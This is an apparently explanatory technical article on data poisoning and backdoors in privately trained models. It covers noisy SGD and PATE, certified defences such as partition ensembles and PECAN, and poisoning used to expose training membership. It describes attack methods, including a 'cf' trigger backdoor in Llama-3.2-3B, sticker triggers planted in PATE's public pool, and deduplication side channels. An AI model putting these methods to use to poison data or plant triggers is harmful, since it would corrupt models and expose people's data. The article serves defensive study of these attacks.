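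Clipping alone reduced the damage from randomly flipped labels. The team trained a logistic regression model to tell dresses from coats and added poisoned records equal to 40% of the clean data. This lowered accuracy by 2.8% of its original value without clipping and by 1.1% with it. Adding noise made the result worse. Clipping failed against an attack built from 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. The model fitted these few repeated points first, then fitted the rest of the data around them. At one clipping length, the damage rose from 17.8% to 21.7%.

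Hong and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which aim to make the model misclassify one chosen input. The attacker inserts a correctly labelled image or purchase record whose internal representation in the network resembles the target's. Against a model trained on purchase records, a single poisoned record succeeded for 47% of targets without a defence and 9% with strong clipping. When the attacker could insert several records, the attack still worked under clipping, but the average number needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

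Clipping limits each record's influence, but several records pushing in the same direction can together overcome that limit. Noise makes this harder, though an attacker with enough records can average it out. Hong and colleagues' results therefore favour clipping against label flips and single poisoned records, but do not show that clipping is all that matters.

The useful settings in Hong and colleagues' experiments also had very little noise, so a small $\varepsilon$ was not what protected these models. One of the best results against a single poison used a noise multiplier $\sigma$ of 0.01. By the Gaussian formula, one step that uses a record then has a Rényi privacy loss of $5{,}000\alpha$, which is too large to give any practical guarantee. Hong and colleagues did not calculate $\varepsilon$, and they acknowledge that their settings need not give meaningful privacy.

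None of these attacks used a trigger, but the team studied gradients from images with a small white square and a false label. These gradients were unusually long only in the early passes over the data. Once the model had learned the square, they looked much like the others. Clipping may therefore slow a backdoor early in training but do little later, so the length of training could be important.

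There is also evidence that private models are more fragile. Oprea and Jagielski trained logistic regression with a noisy loss function to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, and added five mislabelled copies of a test image to the training data. To score each defence, they measured how far the loss on that image rose above its level in an ordinary, unpoisoned model, then divided this by the rise that poisoning caused in an ordinary model, so 0 means a perfect defence and 1 means no benefit. The median score was 9 at $\varepsilon=2$, 17 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 27 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, so stronger privacy came with much higher losses.

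Part of that rise comes from the privacy noise rather than the attack. The score compares a private, poisoned model with an ordinary, clean one, so it includes every error that the noise would have caused anyway. Oprea and Jagielski found that the images most vulnerable to poisoning were also the ones that privately trained models most often misclassified. Their comparison is the right one for someone deciding whether to adopt privacy purely as a defence, since all errors matter to them, but it does not show that privacy gives an attacker more control.

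They also tried clipping without noise. This did better than ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases at the three larger clipping lengths, and usually did worse at the smallest. They concluded that the robustness of earlier private models probably came from clipping and similar features of the training algorithms, not from differential privacy itself.

Some of the apparent benefit of clipping may come from testing it against old attacks. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) found that existing poisoning attacks did poorly against clipping alone. Jagielski and colleagues then designed poisoned records that have the same effect with shorter gradients, and these did much better against noisy SGD. Razmi and colleagues used a standard patch that was not adapted to clipping, so their success rates apply only to attackers who don't try to get around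 it.

### A backdoor in a language model

Work on text goes back at least to 2021, when *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues) proposed private training as a general defence for classifiers. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) used a much larger model, the three-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.2-3B, in *AMULET*, a software library for testing how defences against one risk affect other risks. They fine-tuned it with noisy SGD to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserted the letters "cf" at a random place in some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences a label of its choice.

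The table gives the average share of triggered test sentences that received the attacker's label, over five training runs:

| Poisoned sentences | No defence | Noisy SGD, $\varepsilon=8$ | Noisy SGD, $\varepsilon=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 99% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Poisoning 67 sentences, 0.1% of the training data, almost always planted the backdoor in a model trained without privacy, but almost never in one trained privately. With fifty times as many poisoned sentences, private training made no difference to the backdoor's success. Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at $\varepsilon=8$ and 7.6 at $\varepsilon=1$.

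This answers part of the objection that the useful settings have no real privacy, because $\varepsilon=1$ is a strong guarantee and the model remained useful. But it doesn't show that the guarantee explains the protection. Waheed and colleagues write that the pattern follows the group-privacy bound, which is loosely true, since protection fades as poisoned records accumulate. The bound, however, becomes uninformative long before 67 records, where $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is about $10^{29}$. The Gaussian calculation is uninformative too, because 67 records that always pushed the model in the same direction could shift it by about 18 standard deviations of the noise.

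Moving from $\varepsilon=1$ to $\varepsilon=8$ makes one record's maximum influence roughly six times larger relative to the noise, yet at 67 poisoned sentences the attack's success rate rose only from 2.0% to 3.6%. If noise were blocking the backdoor, weakening it that much should have raised the success rate more. Clipping is the obvious alternative explanation, since both settings use it. Waheed and colleagues did not report a run with clipping and no noise, which would test this directly.

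They propose a mechanism that fits either explanation. Clipping and noise can suppress the influence of a few dozen poisoned sentences, which are outliers. But thousands of them form a group whose gradients share a direction, so limiting each sentence's influence does little to limit their combined influence.

A simple text filter, ONION, was more consistent. It uses a language model to identify and delete out-of-place words, both before training and when the finished model receives an input. It kept the attack's success rate between 7% and 8% at every number of poisoned sentences, and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The trigger it removed was the odd letters "cf", so a trigger made of natural words would presumably be a harder test. Noisy SGD's main advantage over such filters is that it does not depend on recognising the trigger.

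### Tampering with PATE's public examples

The bounds so far apply only to changes in the private data, but PATE also relies on a pool of public examples. Its privacy guarantee covers the labelling of that pool, as *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes, but assumes the pool is fixed. If an attacker changes one public example, neither $\varepsilon$ nor group privacy limits how much the student may change.

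*The 'Sure' Trap* cites work showing that attackers could cheaply alter widely scraped public sources such as Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of image links. They can change a page after a dataset's compilers have indexed it, or edit it just before a scheduled snapshot.

Razmi and colleagues took the public set from the same training data and remarked that requesting fewer labels would remove many of the poisoned images, which implies that the public set contained triggered images. The student never sees the private data, so it needs such images to learn the backdoor, and poisoning the teachers alone is not enough. In this experiment the attacker had poisoned both the teachers and the public set, and a high voting threshold still stopped most of the damage.

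An attacker who controls only the public pool cannot tamper with the teachers, but may still be able to plant a backdoor in the student. The attack described here is based on reasoning, not an experimental result. The attacker adds a sticker only to public photographs that really show speed limit signs. The teachers label these correctly and almost unanimously, so the labels pass the threshold and use very little of the privacy budget. The student then sees the sticker only on speed limit signs and may come to treat it as evidence for that label. Making the signs slightly harder to recognise, though not so hard that the teachers disagree, would encourage the student to rely on the sticker. Adding the sticker to stop signs would backfire, because the teachers would label them as stop signs and the student would learn to ignore the sticker.

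The threshold does not stop this attack, because it removes examples on which the teachers disagree, and they agree on these. Adding noise to the votes does not help much either, because it usually does not overturn a large majority. The student's training set is small, so a few planted images could be enough. Papernot and colleagues trained their original MNIST student on 100 labels, so five planted images would be 5% of its labelled data if the owner happened to select them.

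The attacker might also try to fool the teachers. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so an altered image could make most teachers vote for a wrong label. If one small pattern had this effect on many images, it could serve as the trigger, and the teachers would supply the false labels themselves. This attack is harder because the pattern has to fool enough separately trained teachers for the wrong label to pass the vote threshold.

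Noisy SGD has a similar weakness when it starts from a publicly trained model, as in the CIFAR-10 and Llama experiments. Its guarantee covers the records used in private fine-tuning, not those used to train the starting model. *The 'Sure' Trap* cites evidence that poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of pretraining samples can plant behaviour that survives later training. The clipping and noise in private fine-tuning may not remove that behaviour.

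People can examine public data without any loss of privacy. Before querying the teachers for labels, the owner can remove near-duplicates, compare the pool with older copies of the same source, and look for small patterns that occur almost entirely in images with the same predicted label. The predicted labels should come from a model built without the private records, because querying the teachers for them would use up part of the privacy budget.

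## Certificates against poisoned data for noisy SGD and for voting ensembles

Razmi and colleagues measured how well one backdoor attack worked against noisy SGD and PATE, but a cleverer attack might do better. A certificate proves that no attack changing at most $r$ training records can change the answer to a given input. Reasoning similar to group privacy leads to certificates for noisy SGD. Voting ensembles can be certified more easily, by counting votes.

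### Half the vote gap

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains $k$ models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, as PATE does, but adds no noise and trains no student. The method therefore gives no privacy guarantee and needs all $k$ models to make predictions.

Suppose the leading label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$. Inserting or deleting one record changes one part of the data, so it can change at most one model's vote. At worst that vote moves from the leader to the runner-up, and the gap between them shrinks by 2. After $r$ such changes the gap is still at least $n_1-n_2-2r$, so the answer cannot change as long as

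$$r\;\le\;\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor ,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leader. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part from the original. A certificate of 9 therefore covers nine insertions or four alterations.

The argument fails if one record can affect which models the others go to. Suppose the trainer assigns records to 250 models in turn. An attacker who inserts one record at the front of the list shifts every later record to the next model, which changes all 250 training sets. Levine and Feizi therefore assigned each image by the sum of its pixel values, which depends only on that image. An attacker can then choose which model a poisoned image reaches, but the bound already allows for the worst choice. PATE's privacy proof relies on a similar condition, that Jane's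 record can influence only one teacher.

Training must also be repeatable, or a model's vote might change when its data had not. Levine and Feizi fixed the random seeds and sorted the records in each part before training. They also calculated separate image-normalisation constants for each part, since constants taken from the whole dataset would let one record affect every model.

They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The last column below shows the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%:

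| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

No certificate can exceed $k/2$, so large certificates require many models, but each model then has less data and makes more mistakes. A few dozen images are enough to train a useful model on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the best ensemble withstands nine changes to a dataset of 50,000 images. Razmi and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 attack altered about 500 images, or 1,000 changes, because each altered image counts as two.

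The figures are somewhat pessimistic because they allow for a different set of poisoned records for each test image, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

If the attacker can change only labels, the trainer can do much better, because every model can learn from all the images without their labels and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 such models, the predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 392 changed labels, and overall accuracy was 89.0%.

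Later work has improved the vote-counting bound only modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) split the data more finely and used each piece in several models, which raised certified accuracy by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improved the certificates again by holding a second vote between the two leading labels.

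*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean records to learn, no method trained on $N$ records can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. An ensemble of $N/n$ models, each trained on $n$ records, comes within a constant factor of that limit if it uses the most data-efficient learning method available. If the conjecture is right, larger certificates for CIFAR-10 will have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer images.

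### What PATE's noise does to the gap

Suppose 250 teachers cast 180 votes for one label, 40 for another and 30 for the rest. Without noise, 69 poisoned records cannot change the answer. An attacker must corrupt 70 teachers to produce a tie at 110 votes, and each teacher requires at least one poisoned record. The attacker may need many more than 70 records, since one poisoned record often fails to change a teacher's vote.

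Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, calculated how often PATE's noise overturns a unanimous vote. The same formula works for a divided vote if the gap $g$ between the top two labels replaces the number of teachers:

$$\Pr[\text{runner-up beats leader}]=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=40$, this gives:

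| Teachers that switch | Votes | Winner without noise | Chance that the runner-up beats the leader in PATE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 180–40 | Original leader | 0.7% |
| 35 | 145–75 | Original leader | 11% |
| 70 | 110–110 | Tie | 50% |
| 75 | 105–115 | Former runner-up | 57% |

With noise, the vote fails gradually as more teachers are corrupted, rather than all at once at a threshold. An attacker who corrupts 35 teachers does not change the result of the noiseless vote but makes about one in nine PATE labels wrong. With 75 corrupted teachers, the noiseless vote is always wrong, while the original leader still wins PATE's noisy vote 43% of the time. The Gaussian version of group privacy gives the same percentages, so its bound cannot be improved for a single noisy vote.

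PATE's most probable label changes only when the gap between the top two vote counts closes, as in the noiseless vote. A certificate of half the gap therefore holds for that label, but PATE draws each label only once and may draw a different one. The certificate does not cover the predictions of the student trained on the drawn labels.

### From privacy loss to a certificate

Certificates for noisy SGD also concern the most probable label. Networks trained on the same data can label an image differently because each training run uses new noise and new batches. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a trained network gives the image its most probable label, and $p_2$ the probability that it gives the runner-up. A certificate shows that the same label remains the most probable after poisoning.

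*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates against poisoned data from the privacy profile of training. The profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, including negative $\varepsilon$, while a single pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ describes the algorithm's privacy at only one $\varepsilon$.

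Let $\delta(\varepsilon)$ be the profile for some number of poisoned records, and apply the definition of differential privacy to the event that the network gives the leading label. Its probability on the clean data is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability on the poisoned data, plus $\delta(\varepsilon)$. Rearranging, the leader's probability after poisoning is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon))$. In the same way, the probability that the network does not give the runner-up's label is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon))$. Both bounds hold for every $\varepsilon$, so each can use the value that suits it best. The leader must stay ahead if

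$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)\;+\;\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)\;>\;1 .$$

What remains is to find the profile. Suppose the attacker removes $r_-$ records and adds $r_+$. In one step of noisy SGD, each of these records enters the batch with probability $q$ and shifts the gradient sum by at most 1, measured in units of the clipping length. The worst case occurs when the added records all push in the opposite direction to the removed ones. The attacker's effect on one step is then no easier to detect than the difference between these two mixtures of Gaussians:

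$$P=\sum_{i=0}^{r_-}\binom{r_-}{i}q^i(1-q)^{r_--i}\,\mathcal N(i,\sigma^2),\qquad Q=\sum_{j=0}^{r_+}\binom{r_+}{j}q^j(1-q)^{r_+-j}\,\mathcal N(-j,\sigma^2).$$

$P$ describes the step on the clean data when the batch contains $i$ of the records the attacker removes, and $Q$ describes the step on the poisoned data when the batch contains $j$ of the records the attacker adds. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the expected batch size is 128 out of 50,000 images. If the attacker adds 50 images, 88% of batches contain none of them, 11% contain one, and fewer than 1% contain more.

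To combine the steps, let $L$ be the logarithm of $P/Q$ at a value drawn from $P$. Over a whole run, the relevant quantity is the sum of one independent copy of $L$ for each step. A computer can find the distribution of that sum by repeated convolution, and the profile follows from

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb E\left[\max\left(0,\;1-e^{\varepsilon-L}\right)\right],$$

with $L$ now standing for the total. The researchers used a Google library that gives an upper bound on $\delta$, so numerical error cannot produce a false certificate.

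For $R$ changes in total, they check the inequality separately for each of the $R+1$ ways to divide $R$ into additions and removals. Checking it once, with the worst $\delta$ over all cases, would be quicker but would give smaller certificates.

### How many poisoned records noisy SGD can withstand

When the noise is large and batches are small relative to the dataset, as in these experiments, each step behaves almost like a plain Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma/q$. Over $T$ steps, one record can then shift the outcome by about $\mu=q\sqrt T/\sigma$ standard deviations, and the inequality simplifies to

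$$r\;<\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}{2\mu}.$$

The CIFAR-10 runs had $\sigma=3$ and made eight passes over the data, or 3,125 steps, so $\mu$ is about 0.048. At $\delta=10^{-5}$ this corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx0.16$, far stronger privacy than most users of noisy SGD choose. The table shows how the certificate shrinks at more usual settings:

| Privacy of one training run | Records withstood if $p_1=90\%$, $p_2=10\%$ | If $p_1=99\%$, $p_2=1\%$ |
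| --- | --- | --- |
| $\varepsilon\approx0.16$ | About 26 | About 48 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 4 | 8 |
| $\varepsilon=8$ | 0 | 1 |

At $\varepsilon=8$, where Waheed and colleagues' private training blocked a backdoor made of 67 poisoned sentences, the certificate would cover one record at most.

The researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet and plotted certified accuracy against the number of poisoned records. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their analysis of noisy SGD certified more than earlier work based on Rényi divergence. Certificates shrank as training went on, because poisoned records can affect the model at every step. Under the Gaussian approximation, increasing training from 8 to 15 passes shrinks a certificate by about 27% for the same $p_1$ and $p_2$.

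They also compared noisy SGD with Levine and Feizi's ensembles, using 100 models for CIFAR-10 and between 100 and 200 for MNIST. The certified accuracy of an ensemble of $k$ models has to fall to zero beyond $k/2$ changes, which is 50 changes for 100 models. Noisy SGD has no such fixed limit.

At equal margins, though, the small ensemble does better. A 90–10 split among 100 models certifies about 40 changes, while the same probabilities certify about 26 for noisy SGD at the paper's settings. At 99–1, the figures are about 49 and 48. But the margins will usually differ, because each model in the ensemble trains on only 1% of the data, while each run of noisy SGD trains on all of it but with heavy noise.

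### An error in earlier certificates

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) had already used the sampling and Gaussian noise of noisy SGD to certify predictions. They reported guarantees more than twice as large as those of earlier methods. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* found a mistake in their bound for the case where several records are poisoned.

If the attacker adds $r$ records, the chance that at least one of them is in a batch is $1-(1-q)^r$. Liu and colleagues used this probability correctly, but assumed that the poisoned records together could shift the gradient sum only as far as one record could, when they can shift it $r$ times as far. For example, when every step uses the whole dataset, the faulty bound gives 50 poisoned records the same Rényi privacy loss as one record, but the true worst case is 2,500 times as large.

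The 2026 paper corrects the bound by dividing the noise level by $r$. This makes it valid but extremely pessimistic when $q$ is small, because it treats any batch with one poisoned record as if it contained all of them. Under the CIFAR-10 settings above, with 50 added records, the Rényi divergences of order 2 for one step are:

| Analysis | Privacy loss of one step | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.0017 | No |
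| Same method, corrected | About 270 | Yes |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.0020 | Yes |

At these settings, the faulty bound was only slightly too low, because a batch rarely contains more than one poisoned record. The mixture accounts for how many poisoned records a batch is likely to contain, so it avoids both the error and the enormous penalty of the simple correction. The faulty bound would be much less accurate with larger batches, so the certificates of Liu and colleagues need recalculating before anyone relies on them.

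### A vote over many runs, not one released model

All these certificates for noisy SGD are about the most probable answer over repeated training runs. Most trainers run noisy SGD once and publish the resulting model, and the certificates do not guarantee that model's answer.

For an image with $p_1=90\%$ and $p_2=10\%$ at the CIFAR-10 settings, ten poisoned records could lower the top label's probability to about 79%, and 26 could lower it to about 52%. The certificate still holds at 26 because the top label has not changed, but nearly half of training runs could now misclassify the image. The errors may also occur together, so a single run could produce a model that misclassifies every image with the trigger.

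To use the certificate, the owner must train many networks and let them vote. The exact values of $p_1$ and $p_2$ are unknown, so the researchers estimated them from a sample of networks and used confidence limits. The number of networks trained therefore limits the certificate, even when they all agree. If 100 networks are unanimous, the owner can be 95% confident that $p_1$ is at least 97.0%, which certifies about 39 records at the CIFAR-10 settings. With 1,000 unanimous networks, the certificate rises to about 57 records.

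A thousand runs of noisy SGD take a lot of computation, though the researchers point out that the runs can take place in parallel and before deployment. The runs together process the dataset a thousand times as often as training one ordinary model does. Levine and Feizi's 250 models together process it only about as often as one ordinary model, since each trains on a 250th of it.

Using so many networks also weakens privacy. Each has $\varepsilon\approx0.16$, but all 1,000 are trained on the same records, so publishing them all would give $\varepsilon\approx7$ by the Gaussian approximation. The standard analysis gives the same total if the owner publishes only the networks' votes, without further noise. The certificate applies to the vote, so the $\varepsilon$ of a single run is not the privacy guarantee of the certified system.

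In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) tried to certify a single model instead. Their method follows training step by step and calculates a region that contains every set of parameters the attacker could have produced. If all models in that region give the same answer to an input, the method certifies that answer for the model the owner trained. The attacker may know the starting parameters, the data and the settings, and may either make small changes to records or insert a few arbitrary ones.

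A single model takes far fewer resources to deploy than an ensemble. However, the region may be larger than what an attacker could reach, so the method can fail to certify an answer that no attacker could change. Overestimates also carry over from one step to the next, which makes long training runs harder to certify. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their method with ensembles.

### Poisoned records and a trigger together

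The certificates so far compare predictions on the same input before and after poisoning, so they don't account for the effect of a backdoor's trigger. For a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it, a certificate shows that poisoning did not change the ensemble's prediction, but the sticker might have made a cleanly trained ensemble misclassify the sign too. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) acknowledges that voting ensembles protect against backdoors only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

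Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, removed that assumption. They trained a partition ensemble and then ran a separate check on each network to prove that no allowed trigger could change its answer to the input. A network that fails this check abstains. Let $N_1$ be the number of networks with a proven vote for the leader, $N_2$ the number with a proven vote for the runner-up, and $N_3$ the number that abstain. In the worst case, all the abstaining networks vote for the runner-up, and each poisoned record moves one more vote to it. The ensemble can therefore withstand

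$$r\;\le\;\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes to the training data together with any allowed trigger.

Suppose the 250 models in the earlier example cast the same votes, 180 to 40, but 50 of them abstain. If 150 of the leader's votes and 30 of the runner-up's are proven, the certificate falls from about 70 to about 35 changes.

The trainer may have only the poisoned data when calculating the certificate. Zhang and colleagues proved that the certificate is still valid, because if the poisoned dataset is within $r$ changes of the clean one, the clean dataset is also within $r$ changes of the poisoned one. A certificate of size $r$ calculated on the poisoned data and the triggered input therefore proves that clean data and a clean input would have given the same answer.

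They tested the method on EMBER, a dataset of features taken from harmless programs and malware. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training data and changed up to three features of each malicious program at test time, so that the model would classify it as harmless:

| Defence | Attack succeeds | Correct answer | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 33% | – |
| Partition ensemble alone | 34% | 42% | 24% |
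| PECAN | 2% | 29% | 68% |
| PECAN, made to answer every time | 25% | 75% | – |

The partition ensemble gave certified but wrong answers to a third of the malicious programs. This suggests that the trigger alone would have fooled a cleanly trained ensemble on those programs, a case the ordinary certificate does not cover. PECAN nearly eliminated such errors, mostly by declining to answer. It also gave no answer for 56% of the test programs without triggers, which a human or another system would have to handle.

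On MNIST, PECAN reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 0.5% when 0.2% of the training data was poisoned and the triggers were small patches. The partition ensemble alone did as well, because the best setting of the trigger check made the two methods identical. The check helped more on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, where 6.2% of attacks succeeded against the ensemble alone and 0.9% against PECAN. PECAN gave no answer for 77% of the triggered images in that test.

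Proving that a large network resists every allowed trigger is also slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 42 minutes to certify one small photograph for an ensemble of 100 networks, using one of the stronger checking methods.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* handles triggers by also adding Gaussian noise to the input. For each vote, the system draws a trained network and a noisy copy of the image. A trigger that changes the image by a Euclidean distance of at most $\rho$ is then another Gaussian shift, and its privacy loss is added to that of training. The final inequality stays the same, and the certificate covers the poisoned records and the trigger together.

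The framework covers partition ensembles too. Pick one of the $k$ models at random. If $R$ changes have corrupted at most $R$ of them, the chance of picking a corrupted one is at most $R/k$, and the profile of the whole procedure is

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\frac Rk+\left(1-\frac Rk\right)\delta_{\text{input}}(\varepsilon),$$

where $\delta_{\text{input}}$ is the profile of the noise on the image. Without a trigger, the final inequality reduces to $p_1-p_2>2R/k$, which is Levine and Feizi's half of the vote gap again. The paper counts replacing a record as one change, but if the trainer assigns records by their contents, a replacement can corrupt two models and should count as two.

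An ensemble of 250 models with vote shares of 72% and 16%, as in the 180–40 example, can withstand a trigger of length up to 0.79 times the standard deviation of the input noise if no model is corrupted. The limit falls to 0.46 times the standard deviation with 35 corrupted models and to zero with 70.

These triggers are small. One set of MNIST experiments used input noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and allowed triggers of length up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a 4-by-4 patch that turns black pixels white has length 4, which is 20 times that limit. More input noise would allow larger triggers but make the images harder to recognise. Proofs based on Gaussian noise therefore suit faint changes spread over the whole image, while PECAN can use a check designed for patches.

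## Tampering that exposes other people's data

Certificates limit how far poisoned records can change a model's predictions. But an attacker may instead insert records to learn about other people's data. For example, an attacker who has a copy of Jane Smith's scan may want to know whether a hospital trained its model on it, which would show that she was a patient there. Researchers call this membership inference.

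### Turning an ordinary record into an outlier

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who inserts records once, before training, and can then only query the finished model. They trained image classifiers without privacy protection, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and chose 250 target images. For each target, the attacker inserted copies of the image, all with the same wrong label, then checked how confident the finished model was in the true label.

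With eight copies, 0.03% of the training set, the attacker detected 59% of the targets that were in the training data and wrongly reported 0.1% of those that were not. Without poisoning, the attacker detected 7% at the same false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, poisoning raised the detection rate from 22% to 69%. The team attacked all 250 images at once, so the training data contained up to 4,000 wrong labels, and the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. An experiment with only 50 targets gave similar results.

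The attacker needs the model's output to depend on whether Jane's record is in the data. Inserting only correctly labelled copies of her scan would not achieve this, because the model would then label the scan correctly with or without her record. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the attack with a classifier that gives each input the majority label among its nearest training records, say the nearest five. The attacker inserts four copies of Jane's scan, two with the right label and two with the wrong one, plus a very slightly altered copy with the wrong label. If Jane's record is in the data, the five records nearest to her scan are the four exact copies and her own, and the right label wins 3–2. If it isn't, the altered copy is the fifth nearest and the wrong label wins, so the attacker can tell from one query whether her record is there.

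The same principle applies to neural networks, though the results are less clear-cut. Without poisoning, models were at least 99.98% confident in the true label of one picture of a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. After an attacker added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, confidence in the true label was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had also trained on the correctly labelled picture, and at most 2.4% for models that hadn't.

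The attack did the most harm to the records that had seemed safest. For the 5% of images hardest to detect without poisoning, adding four mislabelled copies of each image raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. For the 5% easiest to detect, the rate was already 73%, and poisoning changed it little. A record's safety therefore depends on the other training data, which the attacker can alter.

The same approach works for other secrets. Tramèr and colleagues hid six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models. An attacker who could choose the text before a number and insert 64 poisoned sentences found it in a median of 230 guesses, down from 9,018 without poisoning. They also considered two parties, such as hospitals, who pool their data to train one model. If one party gives all its records the same label, it can detect half of the other party's records with a false-alarm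 rate of 3%, down from 24%. Cryptography that keeps the parties' inputs secret during training does not prevent this, because the trained model itself leaks the information.

### How much poisoning can gain against noisy SGD

Differential privacy limits this attack because Jane's guarantee holds whatever the other records contain. Adding more poisoned records does not weaken her guarantee, but it quickly weakens the bound on backdoors.

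By the inequality behind the audits, an attacker whose false-alarm rate is FP can detect Jane's record with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FP}+\delta$. For noisy SGD, the Gaussian formula for backdoors, applied to a single record, gives a tighter, approximate limit of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FP})+\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the largest shift one record can cause, in standard deviations. With $\delta=10^{-5}$ and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the highest possible detection rates are:

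| Proven $\varepsilon$ | Limit from $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone | Limit from Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | Nearly 100% | 7.7% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 64% |

At $\varepsilon=8$, even an attacker who wrote all the other records could do little better than the 7% that Tramèr and colleagues' attack achieved against an unprotected model without poisoning. At $\varepsilon=20$, the guarantee would allow an attack as successful as theirs was on CIFAR-10 with eight poisoned copies.

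This matters to trainers who accept a large $\varepsilon$ because the leakage they measure is small. Suppose a trainer uses $\varepsilon=20$, and membership inference on the finished model detects 1% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That result describes ordinary records among ordinary data, so it is reassuring only if nobody tampers with the data. If someone poisons the next training set, the detection rate for a chosen record could rise as far as 64% without violating the privacy guarantee. Audits in which the attacker inserts the record under test come closer to the worst case, so they are a better guide here than tests on typical records.

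An attacker may also corrupt the results of membership tests. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of language models to make these tests give wrong answers about chosen texts, and existing tests then performed far worse than random guessing. They also proved that a test's accuracy trades off against its robustness to such poisoning.

Instead of noisy SGD, *Truth Serum* tested a simpler defence that caps each record's loss, which limits the record's influence but adds no noise. With a cap of 1, poisoning helped the attacker only moderately, and inserting more than one poisoned copy made the attack less successful at low false-alarm rates. A cap of 0.001 lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. The attack then did little better than chance without poisoning, but poisoning still increased its success up to threefold. The cap of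 1 had no effect on the attacker who controlled half the data. Limiting each record's influence helps, but it gives no privacy guarantee without noise.

### Removing duplicates before training

The guarantee holds for the dataset that noisy SGD receives, which may differ from the one the trainer collected. Trainers often remove duplicates before training. If Jane's record appears ten times, a guarantee for one record is too weak to cover her, so *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) recommends removing duplicates even when training with differential privacy.

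Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that an attacker can exploit this step. They inserted 256 altered versions of a target image into CIFAR-10, each similar enough to the target to count as a duplicate of it but not of any other altered version. The software removes all the altered versions if the target is in the dataset and keeps them all if it is not. One person's record therefore determines whether 256 others reach the training algorithm, and the attacker only has to find out whether the model trained on those to learn whether the target was present.

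| $\varepsilon$ stated for noisy SGD | Measured lower limit for the whole system |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

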